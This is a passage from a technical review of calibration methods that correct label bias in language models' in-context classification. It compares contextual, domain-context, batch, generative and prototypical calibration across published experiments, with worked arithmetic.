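Domain-context calibration differs from contextual calibration in three ways: it uses words instead of a placeholder, uses more of them, and takes them from the dataset. Fei and colleagues tested these differences separately with GPT-J.

Replacing "N/A" with just one random English word raised the average score. On three sentiment datasets, correcting with "N/A" left GPT-J leaning slightly towards "positive", and a longer string of repeated "N/A" increased the lean. The same number of random English words produced no such lean. Subtracting the "N/A" score can tilt reviews towards "positive" only if that score is too low, so GPT-J must have scored "N/A" as more negative than a balanced set of reviews. This is plausible because people mostly write "N/A" when something is missing.

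Lengthening the random English text to the dataset's average length raised the score again, and using words from the dataset instead raised it much further. On the hate-speech tweets, GPT-J's answers became steadily more balanced as the number of dataset words grew, whereas adding English words did not remove the lean towards "hate". A handful of words was too few to represent the dataset's vocabulary.

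### Probes for pairs of texts

Neither kind of probe is obviously neutral when the input has two parts. Zhou and colleagues found this with QNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Contextual calibration puts "N/A" in both places. The model may treat the two identical strings as a match, in which case the probe would favour "entailment". Random words avoid the exact match, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model finds accidental relations between them and the worked examples.

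PaLM 2-S, the small version of a Google model from 2023, got 81.2% right with one worked example and no correction. Its accuracy fell to 56.9% after contextual calibration and 65.6% after domain-context calibration. Guessing would give about 50%. Both corrections also lowered the model's average accuracy across the 13 datasets, most of which involve pairs of texts.

For example, suppose a prompt has no bias, but the model gives the matching pair of "N/A" strings a 90% probability of entailment, which is a log-odds of 2.2. The method subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds of every real pair. If a sentence does answer its question and scores 1.5, its score falls to $-0.7$ and the model gets it wrong.

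By this arithmetic, a probe that favours entailment should push the corrected answers away from entailment, yet Zhou and colleagues describe the scores after both corrections as biased towards it. They offer the matching strings only as a hypothesis, and it does not seem to predict the direction of the error they plotted. Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the match is essential. Their models still had trouble predicting "not entailment" when given only one of the two texts, which left nothing to match.

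The failure also does not occur in every model. With the larger PaLM 2-L, the same two corrections raised accuracy on QNLI from 64.7% to 69.7% and 69.0%. In *RBCorr*, contextual calibration added 11.7 points to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the entailment dataset SNLI, more than either of the two corrections based on real inputs, but the balance of the model's answers hardly improved. On MultiNLI, another entailment dataset, accuracy rose by 8.7 points and the imbalance did not change. The correction may have replaced one bias with another that reduced accuracy less.

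### Tests on newer models

Content-free probes are still in use. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses "N/A" as a baseline, measured separately for each order of the labels in the prompt. The bias that these probes are meant to remove also persists. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found substantial label bias in ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters across 279 tasks, even after calibration. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that the calibration results come from models of 2021 to 2024, and reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models are still extremely biased towards "yes" or "no".

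Most tests of the probes use open models of modest size, partly because the methods need a probability for every label. Commercial services that provide probabilities at all typically give them for only the 20 most likely words.

*RBCorr* reports that contextual calibration raised the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B model by 6.6 to 11.8 points on four sets of yes-no questions. The instruction-tuned version gained at most 3.2 points and lost 0.1 on one set, partly because it had less bias to begin with. The method did badly on multiple-choice questions.

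*RBCorr* also tested whether corrections carry over from one dataset to another, as they should if the offset is the same for every input. It computed the corrections for 12 models by averaging over real questions. With the model and prompt format held fixed, only 22% of the transfers between datasets kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. This criterion is strict, and it means little where there was hardly any bias to remove, but a constant offset should have met it more often.

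A different problem appears when labels are longer than one token, the word or piece of a word that a model predicts at each step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, corrected the probability of whole labels, some of which were phrases such as "card delivery estimate". Their five probes were "N/A", a mask marker, an empty string, a single space and "Lorem ipsum". Over eight datasets, contextual calibration cut the average macro-F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from 54.2 to 15.4. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long label can have a tiny probability on the probe. Dividing by that probability inflates the label's score so much that the label ranks first regardless of the input.

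Better probes did not fix this. Random dataset words gave 17.7, and averages over real inputs gave 22.2. Adjusting for length first, by taking the $n$th root of the probability of a label with $n$ tokens, did help. The three corrections then scored 63.5, 65.6 and 65.9. The $n$th root divides each label's log probability by $n$, so this remedy rescales the scores as well as shifting them. With this adjustment, random dataset words beat the five fixed strings by only about 2 points, compared with 9 for GPT-J across Fei and colleagues' datasets. However, the datasets here covered topics, customer requests and one set of graded reviews, and included none of the detection tasks on which Fei and colleagues found the largest domain effects.

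### The probe or the additive model

If both kinds of random text are neutral, GPT-J's probabilities of 0.50 and 0.95 contradict the strictest of the four hypotheses, that a single offset applies to every input. If the words from the tweets instead count as evidence of hate, with $t = 2.94$, the probabilities are consistent with a single offset.

A simpler defense of additive corrections is that the failures came from poor probes rather than from the subtraction itself. Zhou and colleagues blame content-free inputs for the failures on QNLI, and keep a constant shift in batch calibration. Gundem and colleagues, though critical of constant corrections, express contextual, domain-context and batch calibration as three estimates of the same quantity, the model's label marginal in a given context. A bad estimate will produce a bad correction even where the true offset is constant.

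The best evidence for this reply comes from Guo and Yuan. With eight worked examples, the model gave nearly every query the same answer in 45 of their 86 combinations of model and label pair. Correcting with "N/A", the mask marker and the empty string restored a reasonable balance in 16 of the 45. Correcting with random words from the dataset also did so in 16, 15 of them the same. Subtracting the average score of the real queries rebalanced all 45 and restored accuracy in 36. The accuracy result is more informative, because centring the scores makes balance almost automatic.

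In the 38 most extreme cases, the probes always leaned in the same direction as the real queries, but often not far enough. Guo and Yuan divided the probes' log-odds by the average log-odds of the queries. A ratio of 0.5 means the correction removes half the lean. The correction restored balance in none of the 18 cases with a ratio below 0.55, and in four out of five with a ratio of at least 0.8. A larger constant would have worked in many cases where the measured one failed.

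A poor probe can be poor in two ways, though, and only one of them is compatible with a single offset for any input. The probe may have a leaning of its own, so that $t(p)$ is 0.8, say, instead of zero. Or the prompt may move the probe by a different amount from real inputs. These have different consequences, because under the strict hypothesis the corrected score is

$$s(x,C) - s(p,C) = t(x) - t(p)$$

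The context has dropped out. Even with a biased probe, every prompt should therefore give the same corrected labels, and accuracy should not depend on the worked examples at all. (Averaging probabilities over three probes would leave a little variation.)

The standard deviations reported by Zhao and colleagues allow a rough check of the strict hypothesis. For the 175B model on AG News, the correction reduced the spread across example sets from 10.9 points to 1.3, close to what the hypothesis predicts. For the 2.7B model, the spread was still 7.8 points on film reviews after correction, and on question types it rose from 11.5 to 13.2. Averaging the probes is unlikely to account for so much remaining spread, so the worked examples must have affected some inputs differently from others in the smaller model. The figures don't show whether the effect differed between the probes and the real inputs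 or among the real inputs.

One of Guo and Yuan's cases suggests that calibration can fail because the prompt affects the probes differently from real inputs. LLaDA-8B-Base, the version of LLaDA without chat training, leaned heavily towards "positive" on film reviews. Contextual calibration brought the share of "positive" answers down to between 56% and 61% with up to 16 worked examples, but with 24 the calibrated share was back at 100%. The extra examples moved the reviews much further than they moved "N/A" and the other probes. A positive slope common to probes and reviews would not explain this, because multiplying $t(x) - t(p)$ by a positive number cannot change its sign.

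These results are evidence against the hypothesis that the offset is the same for every input, including the version that allows for a biased probe. They are consistent with one offset per context and dataset, which all the reviews might share even though "N/A" does not. To rule that out, an experiment would have to show that changing the prompt shifts the logits for two real inputs from the same dataset by different amounts.

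Fei and colleagues ran the closest test to this in the work on probes. They took the longest and shortest tenth of the texts in each of their 24 datasets and corrected GPT-J's scores using random English text of various lengths. The corrections worked better when the probes and inputs were of similar length, so the best constant may differ between long and short texts in the same dataset. But they measured each correction against the true labels, within the same kind of prompt. GPT-J's scores for long texts might be biased in the same way under every prompt, or the long texts might contain a different mix of labels. Either could explain the result without the effect of the prompt varying with the input.

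## How scores are distributed over real inputs

A probe input such as "N/A" gives one score per prompt, and the prompt may affect real inputs differently. Scoring a whole test set avoids this problem and gives hundreds of scores to compare. If the offset is constant, changing the prompt shifts the distribution of log-odds without changing its shape, and the best cut-off between the classes shifts by the same amount.

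### Moving the cut-off

Zhao and colleagues plotted the scores of real reviews under the sentiment prompt for which a cut-off of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. They describe that cut-off as optimal, so 94% is about the best any constant correction could do for this prompt. The remaining 6% could be reviews that the model misreads under every prompt, or ones that this prompt affected differently from the rest. The plot covers only one prompt, so it cannot be used to tell these apart.

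Han and colleagues tested a range of cut-offs with four prompts on two models, GPT-2 Large (0.8 billion parameters) and GPT-J. Each prompt had a range of cut-offs that gave high accuracy, and accuracy fell towards chance well outside that range. These ranges differed between prompts and between models, and they generally did not include the conventional cut-off of 0.50. Offsets that differ between prompts would explain this pattern, but offsets combined with positive slopes would explain it equally well.

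### Stable rankings with unstable labels

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* separates the position of the cut-off from the ranking of the inputs. Its main test used GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on SST-2 film reviews. Each prompt contained four worked examples, whose class balance and order varied between prompts (one arrangement was positive, negative, positive, positive). Each arrangement had three runs.

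Macro-F1 at the usual cut-off hardly reached 0.8 on average and varied widely with the arrangement, while AUROC, which does not depend on the cut-off, typically exceeded 0.95 and barely changed. GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J showed similar trends.

Within one context, ranking reviews by log-odds is the same as ranking them by $R_C(x)$, the ratio of a review's probabilities under the two labels. This ranking was good under every prompt, so the paper concludes that the model's distributions of positive and negative reviews are roughly right regardless of the prompt, and that the context mainly changes the label marginal.

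The resulting correction is called *generative calibration*. The model writes 100 new reviews in the same context and labels each one, and the average label probabilities estimate the label marginal. In the paper's example, the prompt contains two positive reviews and no negative ones, and the estimated marginal for "positive" is 0.96. The method subtracts $\log(0.96/0.04) = 3.18$ from the log-odds of every real review, so a review counts as positive only if its original probability of being positive exceeds 0.96. GPT2-XL's marginal for "positive" fell below 0.5 only when all four worked examples were negative.

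Across 12 datasets and 12 models of 0.8 to 33 billion parameters, generative calibration raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points. It also made results depend less on the worked examples. When GPT2-XL classified news by topic with ten different sets of examples, the standard deviation of its score fell from 0.25 to 0.03 with generative calibration and to 0.10 with contextual calibration. These gains are some evidence for label shift, because an offset measured on model-written reviews would not suit real reviews if the model badly misrepresented what reviews in each class are like.

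The AUROC result supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws from it, because slopes and other increasing distortions of the scores leave AUROC unchanged. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that a high AUROC is necessary but not sufficient for the model's class distributions to match the true ones. It adds that the method needs only a good ranking, because it only resets the threshold. This is a sound defence of the correction, but it doesn't show whether the bias is constant.

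The ranking can change while the AUROC stays the same. An AUROC of 0.95 means that 5% of the pairs of one positive and one negative review are in the wrong order. If two prompts got different pairs wrong, the order would change in up to 10% of pairs between the prompts, and the AUROC would still be 0.95 for both.

### Rankings that depend on the context

Changing the context can change AUROC. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had given to questions from four datasets, and measured the probability of each fixed answer after different prompts. The average AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones by this probability was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and a confidence level. The AUROC rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. Applying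 the same offset or positive slope to every answer's score cannot change AUROC, so the context must have reordered the answers.

However, the scores in this experiment were probabilities of free-form answers, not of fixed label words. Such a probability depends both on how likely the answer is to be right and on how likely the model is to phrase it that way. Most of the rise came from changing the instruction, and asking for only a short guess accounted for much of it. This is plausibly because the bare question left the form of the answer open, so differences in phrasing obscured differences in correctness. Phrasing would cause much less reordering if "positive" and "negative" were the only options.

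*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a closer test, with two fixed label words and scores in log-odds. Six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, and versions of them further trained as assistants, judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The prompt included one sentence giving the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%. This sentence contained no information about any particular text, so by Bayes' rule it should affect only the label marginal. When the stated share changed from 20% to 80%, a perfectly rational judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by the same amount for every text, $\log(0.8/0.2) - \log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77$.

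Laubrock analysed the answers with *signal detection theory*, which separates a judge's *sensitivity* (how well its scores distinguish two classes) from its *criterion* (where the cut-off lies). The new base rate moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates, so the criterion could not move.

Sensitivity changed much less, by 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction. Laubrock computes it from the AUROC, and a change of that size would raise a chance-level model's AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.54. But a constant offset would not change sensitivity, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, when about four would be expected by chance. The sentence therefore reordered some texts. Many of these models were close to chance on the task, which makes reordering easier because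 small disturbances can swap texts with nearly equal scores.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, similarly found that activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal states, moved the criterion in open models without significantly changing sensitivity. Steering acts inside the model rather than through the prompt, so this result is only indirect evidence about prompt bias.

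The log-odds of individual texts contain more information than either summary measure. Laubrock subtracted each text's score at the 20% base rate from its score at 80%:

| | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in log-odds, by model | 0.18 to 1.40 | 3.67 to 10.93 (1.21 in one model) |
| Standard deviation of the shift across texts | 0.08 to 0.33 | up to 3.14 |
| Standard deviation of scores within a class | 0.21 to 0.53 | 0.61 to 2.89 |

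The shift in the base models varied little in absolute terms, and Laubrock calls it nearly uniform. Part of the variation may be numerical error, since running one of the models on different hardware changed individual scores by up to 0.10. But the base models' scores for texts of the same class differed little to begin with. A shift that varies by 0.33 could reorder many texts if their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5.

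Further training made the shift much less uniform. A standard deviation of 3.14 across texts is far too large to be rounding error, so at least one of these models did not apply a constant offset. A slope could explain the variation if texts with higher scores also shifted more. The trained models generally gave more extreme log-odds, which makes some rescaling plausible. The size of the shift also depended on the wording of the sentence. When the sentence named the human share first, the average shift for Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61.

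### Prototypical calibration

Generative calibration uses the distribution of scores only to set one cut-off. Prototypical calibration, by Han and colleagues, also uses the shape of the distribution, by estimating a cluster of scores for each label from unlabelled inputs.

The method represents each input by a list of log-probabilities, one per label. If $o_n$ is the logit for label $n$ and there are $N$ labels, the $n$th entry is

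$$x_n = \log\frac{e^{o_n}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{o_i}}$$

The rest of the procedure has four steps.

1. **Fit the clusters.** The method assumes that the scores come from a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of $N$ bell-shaped distributions:

$$P(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, P_G(x\mid \mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

$\mu_n$ is the centre of cluster $n$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma_n$ describes its spread in every direction, and $\alpha_n$ is its share of the inputs. The *expectation-maximisation* algorithm estimates all three. It calculates the probability that each input belongs to each cluster, re-estimates the clusters from those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

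2. **Match clusters to labels.** The fitted clusters have no names. The method tries to give each label to a cluster whose centre has a high log-probability for that label, and chooses the matching with the highest total. Suppose one cluster is centred on a 0.9 probability of "positive" and the other on 0.6. Calling the first positive and the second negative gives $\log 0.9 + \log 0.4 = -1.02$. The opposite matching gives $\log 0.1 + \log 0.6 = -2.81$, so the first matching wins. The second cluster becomes the negative one even though the model leans towards "positive" there too.

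3. **Choose among several fits.** Expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad guess. Han and colleagues therefore run it 100 times from different starting points and keep the fit with the best matching total. Keeping the fit with the highest likelihood, the usual choice, worked less well. For GPT-J with eight worked examples on encyclopedia topics, it gave 83.8% accuracy instead of 95.1%.

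4. **Predict.** A new input gets the label of the cluster with the highest $P_G(x\mid\mu_n,\Sigma_n)$. This step leaves out the shares $\alpha_n$, because the labels may not be equally common in the unlabelled sample and in the test set.

With two labels, the matching step always assigns "positive" to the cluster whose centre leans further towards "positive". The method can therefore correct an offset or a positive slope, but not a prompt that makes the model score negative reviews as more positive than positive ones.

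Han and colleagues tested five models of 0.8 to 176 billion parameters on nine datasets, with zero, one, four and eight worked examples. Prototypical calibration raised accuracy by 13 percentage points on average over no correction and by 6 over contextual calibration. These are the average accuracies for four of the models with four worked examples:

| Model | Parameters | Uncorrected | Contextual | Prototypical |
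|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8B | 45.8 | 60.4 | 67.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | 62.1 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-J | 6B | 68.0 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 78.5 |

The largest model gained the least, partly because its uncorrected accuracy was already the highest. The method failed with GPT-2-XL on the entailment dataset RTE. Han and colleagues think the task was too hard for a model of that size, so its scores did not separate the classes into useful clusters.

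On film reviews, prototypical calibration removed most of the variation in accuracy caused by the choice of worked examples. Across five sets of four examples, GPT-2-XL's mean accuracy was 66.3% uncorrected (standard deviation 13.7 points), 79.9% with contextual calibration (10.2 points) and 90.4% with prototypical calibration (0.6 points). But prototypical calibration fits new clusters for every prompt, so it would adapt to a change of slope as readily as to a change of offset. The comparison with contextual calibration also doesn't separate the effect of using real inputs instead of strings such as "N/A" from the effect of allowing a more flexible boundary. The 6-point gain could come mostly from the real inputs.

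### When the boundary curves

The boundary between two clusters lies where an input is equally likely under both. Taking logarithms of the two bell-shaped distributions and rearranging gives

$$(x-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma_1^{-1}(x-\mu_1) - (x-\mu_2)^{\top}\Sigma_2^{-1}(x-\mu_2) = \log\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|}$$

Expanding the left-hand side gives squared terms in $x$. If the two clusters have the same covariance matrix, these terms cancel and the boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more than two labels. Otherwise, they remain and the boundary curves.

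A boundary can be curved even when the prompt adds the same amount to every input, if one class is more spread out than the other. A curved boundary therefore does not by itself show that the right correction depends on the input. With two labels, this is easiest to see in log-odds, where a boundary is one or more cut-offs on a line.

Suppose that, in a context with no offset, the log-odds of negative reviews follow a bell curve with a mean of $-2$ and a standard deviation of 1, and those of positive reviews follow one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The curves cross at $-6.33$ and $-0.34$. A review is more likely to be negative between these values and positive outside them. Almost no reviews score below $-6.33$, but the positive curve is higher there because it is wider. If the standard deviations were equal, the curves would cross only once, at zero.

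If the prompt adds a constant offset of 1.5 to every review's score, the means move to $-0.5$ and 3.5, the standard deviations stay the same, and both crossings move by exactly 1.5, to 1.16 and $-4.83$. Subtracting 1.5 from every score would undo the prompt's effect. The second crossing was there before the offset, so it comes from the reviews and how the model scores them, not from the prompt.

Finding evidence against a constant offset requires comparing the clusters in different contexts. A change in their widths in log-odds would be one example of such evidence, but unchanged widths would not prove the offset constant, because inputs could still swap places within a cluster.

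The log-probabilities that Han and colleagues use complicate this comparison. They chose this scale over plain probabilities for its better accuracy, which probably comes from the scores looking more like bell curves. But an offset of 1.5 in log-odds raises the log-probability of "positive" by 0.49 for a review that starts at log-odds of 0, and by 1.35 for one that starts at $-3$. A constant offset can therefore change the fitted widths and, as a result, the shape of the boundary. Testing the hypothesis would first require converting the scores back to log-odds.

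Classes with unequal spreads seem to occur in practice. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compares the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions from Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama-3-8B. The standard graphical estimate of the incorrect answers' spread divided by the correct answers' spread was below 1 in all 42 conditions, meaning that scores for correct answers varied more. In one typical condition, this ratio ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, depending on the model. Fitting two bell curves directly gave the same ratio for Mistral but ratios closer to 1, or above it, for the Llama models, so the Llama scores were probably not quite bell-shaped. These scores are for whole generated answers, so they show only that it isn't safe to assume equal spreads.

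### Unstable fits

A flexible boundary takes more data to estimate, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced batch calibration, tested the method on two sizes of PaLM 2 with one worked example per class. The table shows some of their accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across five sets of examples.

| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | Prototypical |
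|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | PaLM 2-S | 81.2 ± 1.9 | 69.8 ± 17.7 |
| QNLI | PaLM 2-L | 64.7 ± 3.5 | 61.0 ± 15.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | PaLM 2-L | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 64.4 ± 22.4 |
| RTE (entailment) | PaLM 2-L | 75.1 ± 2.1 | 86.6 ± 2.6 |
| CB (entailment) | PaLM 2-S | 45.7 ± 10.6 | 81.1 ± 9.4 |
| Average of 13 | PaLM 2-S | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Average of 13 | PaLM 2-L | 75.2 | 76.1 |

The large gains on some datasets and losses on others nearly cancelled out. On QNLI, the plotted clusters did not match the true classes. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and the instability of expectation-maximisation. The algorithm is fitted without correct labels, so it may also separate the inputs by something other than the answer, such as how closely a sentence repeats the wording of its question.

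The amount of data needed seems to depend on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that prototypical calibration needed more than 500 unlabelled inputs before its accuracy settled. Han and colleagues had found that a few were enough to beat contextual calibration on two sets of film reviews and on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. The failures on harder tasks are a reason to prefer a simpler correction, but they are not evidence that the bias is constant, because expectation-maximisation can miss the true classes whether the best boundary is straight or curved.

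## Corrections that subtract one average per prompt and dataset

Prototypical calibration depends on the shape of the score distribution, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Batch calibration, by Zhou and colleagues, needs much less data because it uses only the average score.

### How batch calibration works

For a batch of $m$ real, unlabelled inputs, the method averages the log-probability of each label $y$ and then picks the label that most exceeds its own average:

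$$\bar\ell_y = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_M(y\mid x_i,C), \qquad \hat y(x) = \arg\max_y\left[\log P_M(y\mid x,C) - \bar\ell_y\right]$$

With two labels, this amounts to subtracting the average log-odds, $\bar s(C)$. Suppose three reviews have log-odds of 3.5, 1.2 and 0.4, so the uncorrected model labels all of them positive. Subtracting their average, 1.7, leaves 1.8, $-0.5$ and $-1.3$, so only the first review is still labeled positive.

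If the prompt adds the same $b(C)$ to every input in the dataset, the average is $\bar t + b(C)$, where $\bar t$ is the average of the inputs' own contributions. The corrected score is then

$$s(x,C) - \bar s(C) = t(x) - \bar t$$

The context no longer appears in the result. The correction is exactly right if $\bar t$ is zero, that is, if the evidence for the two labels balances over the batch.

The method reuses the scores of the inputs it has to classify, so it needs no extra runs of the model. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, about ten unlabelled inputs were enough for good accuracy. It does need a batch, though, and inputs often arrive a few at a time. For that case they keep a running estimate. If $r_n$ is the estimate after $n$ small batches and $\hat b_{n+1}$ is the average over the next one, the new estimate is

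$$r_{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}\,r_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\,\hat b_{n+1}$$

This is an ordinary cumulative average. If the first three batches average 1.2 and the fourth averages 2.0, the estimate becomes 1.4. The correction is rougher for early inputs than for later ones.

Another version uses labelled data to learn a strength, $\gamma$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the average. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives plain batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues try values from $-5$ to 5 and keep the one with the best accuracy on 128 labelled examples per class. Because $\gamma$ multiplies only the average, the correction is still the same for every input. With two labels, the search can reach nearly any cut-off unless the average is close to zero. The gain over plain batch calibration therefore indicates how far the average is from the best constant.

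Over 13 datasets, the learned strength raised the mean accuracy of PaLM 2-S only from 74.3% to 75.3%. The largest improvement, from 75.0% to 83.9%, was on the entailment dataset CB, which has only 56 test inputs, so the model got five more right. On four other entailment datasets, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points, presumably because the strength learned from the labelled sample was not quite right for the test set.

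### Results with PaLM 2

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave two sizes of PaLM 2 one worked example per class and computed the average for batch calibration over the whole test set. Batch calibration raised the mean accuracy over the 13 datasets from 66.2% to 74.4% for PaLM 2-S and from 75.2% to 81.1% for PaLM 2-L. Contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4% for PaLM 2-S and raised it to 77.8% for PaLM 2-L. The table shows individual results in per cent, with the standard deviation across five sets of worked examples.

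| Dataset | Model | Uncorrected | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | PaLM 2-L | 93.2 ± 5.2 | 95.8 ± 0.6 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | PaLM 2-L | 64.7 ± 3.5 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| Adversarial entailment (ANLI-R1) | PaLM 2-S | 46.2 ± 4.2 | 59.8 ± 0.5 |
| Same word, same meaning? (WiC) | PaLM 2-L | 51.4 ± 1.9 | 64.8 ± 8.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | PaLM 2-L | 82.6 ± 0.8 | 79.6 ± 1.4 |
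| Paraphrases (MRPC) | PaLM 2-L | 73.2 ± 1.2 | 70.4 ± 2.6 |

On QNLI, where the "N/A" probe had done badly, averaging over real inputs gained 23 points. The benefit nearly vanished without worked examples. PaLM 2-S's average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, and its accuracy on CB fell from 85.7% to 67.9%.

The standard deviations allow a sharper test of the additive model than those for contextual calibration, because the average comes from real inputs instead of probes. If the corrected score is $t(x) - \bar t$, all five sets of worked examples should again give the same accuracy, with or without a shared positive slope.

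Results on film reviews come close to this prediction, with standard deviations of 0.15 points for PaLM 2-S and 0.55 for PaLM 2-L. On WiC the standard deviation is 8.6 points, which means that the worked examples moved some inputs differently from others. Changing the template had a similar effect on the entailment dataset RTE. Across ten templates, the accuracy of PaLM 2-S ranged from 76.9% to 84.5% before correction and from 80.9% to 88.1% after it. The correction helped on average, but the spread only fell from 7.6 to 7.2 points. If each template had added a constant offset, the correction would have removed the spread.

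### When one class dominates the batch

Batch calibration treats the whole average as bias. If most of the batch belongs to one class, part of that average is evidence for that class, and the method subtracts it too.

Suppose 90% of the reviews in a batch are positive and the prompt adds no bias. Suppose also that the log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for positive reviews and $-2$ for negative ones. With the cut-off at zero, the model labels 98% of the reviews correctly. The average log-odds is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 1.6$, so batch calibration moves the cut-off to 1.6. About a third of the positive reviews score below that, so accuracy drops to 69%.

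If the prompt adds 1.5 to every review's score, the average rises to 3.1 and the corrected scores are the same as before. Batch calibration has removed the prompt's entire effect, along with 1.6 of genuine evidence. Accuracy would be 69% under any prompt of this kind, so a method can give consistent results across prompts and still misclassify many reviews.

Unequal class sizes may explain some of the losses with PaLM 2. In the run without worked examples, the four largest losses were on CB, MRPC, QQP and BoolQ, which all have unequal classes. But batch calibration can still help on such datasets. With one worked example per class, it raised the accuracy of PaLM 2-S on QQP from 63.9% to 71.5%, probably because the prompt's bias was larger than the error from the unequal classes.

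*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* identifies its assumption that classes are equally common as its main limitation. The obvious remedy is to estimate the true class proportions first. The paper mentions experiments with two standard estimators, but calls this estimation challenging with only a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test set.

If labels are available, a simpler remedy is to average within each class and then average the class averages. In the example with an offset of 1.5, positive reviews average 3.5 and negative ones $-0.5$. The midpoint is 1.5, the amount the prompt added, however many reviews of each kind the batch contains. This works because the two class averages are equally far from zero, on opposite sides, when the prompt adds nothing.

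*Beyond Performance* obtains the labels from the prompt itself. Its method, leave-one-out calibration, removes each worked example in turn and has the model label it using the others. It then averages the probabilities within each label and combines these averages. The method assumes that a prompt with one example missing has nearly the same bias as the full prompt. With 8 or 16 examples, it beat contextual and domain-context calibration on accuracy and bias across the study's 279 tasks, although considerable bias remained. In the same tests, contextual calibration gave little or no gain and often made instruction-tuned models worse.

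*RBCorr*, by Bhatt and Ivanova, uses a separate set of labelled questions instead. It draws 100 questions in which each answer option is correct equally often, averages each option's log-probability over them, and subtracts these averages from the options' scores on the remaining questions. Apart from the balanced sample, this is batch calibration. The study covers 12 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama-3.1 families. The table shows how three corrections changed the accuracy of the base Llama-3.1-8B model, in percentage points.

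| Questions | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Contextual | Batch | *RBCorr* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes or no | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension, yes or no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Science and technology, four choices | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Humanities, four choices | 52.5 | −10.0 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Social science, four choices | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

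The test sets were already balanced, so the balanced sample had little room to improve the results, and the last two columns have similar values.

The losses from contextual calibration on four-choice questions have a different cause. *RBCorr* measures bias as half the total difference between the model's answer shares and equal shares, so 0 means perfect balance. On the social science questions, the model had almost no bias to correct, at 0.04, but contextual calibration raised the figure to 0.39. The model must have had a preference for some letters on "N/A" that it did not have on real questions, so subtracting that preference created a bias. The two methods that averaged over real questions subtracted little and did little harm.

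### Label collapse

Small biases are hard to tell apart from ordinary mistakes. Guo and Yuan studied the extreme case, which they call *label collapse*, where the model gives nearly every query the same answer. They count a condition as collapsed if at least 80% of the answers are the same and accuracy is no higher than 60%. Each condition has 200 queries, half from each class, so a model that always answers "positive" scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a model whose scores contain no information about the class from one whose scores are informative but shifted by a large offset, but centring the scores can.

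They used film reviews and a set of safety statements, with 20 pairs of label words. Ten pairs were opposites such as "fast" and "slow", which replaced "positive" and "negative" on the same film reviews. All five models collapsed onto "circle" when the labels were "circle" and "square", but none collapsed with "strong" and "weak". In 73% of the collapsed combinations of model and label pair, the model already favoured the same word when the prompt contained no worked examples.

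In Guo and Yuan's test with eight worked examples, 45 of the 86 conditions collapsed. The table shows, for each model, how many conditions collapsed and how many of those each correction returned to balance, meaning that between 20% and 80% of the answers were positive.

| Model | Collapsed | Contextual calibration | Query-conditional PMI | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 14 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
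| iLLaDA-8B-Base | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 45 | 16 | 4 | 45 |

*Query-conditional PMI* (short for pointwise mutual information) subtracts the log-odds that the model gives the same query with no worked examples. The reference is therefore different for every query. If $C_0$ is the prompt without examples, the additive model predicts

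$$s(x,C) - s(x,C_0) = b(C) - b(C_0)$$

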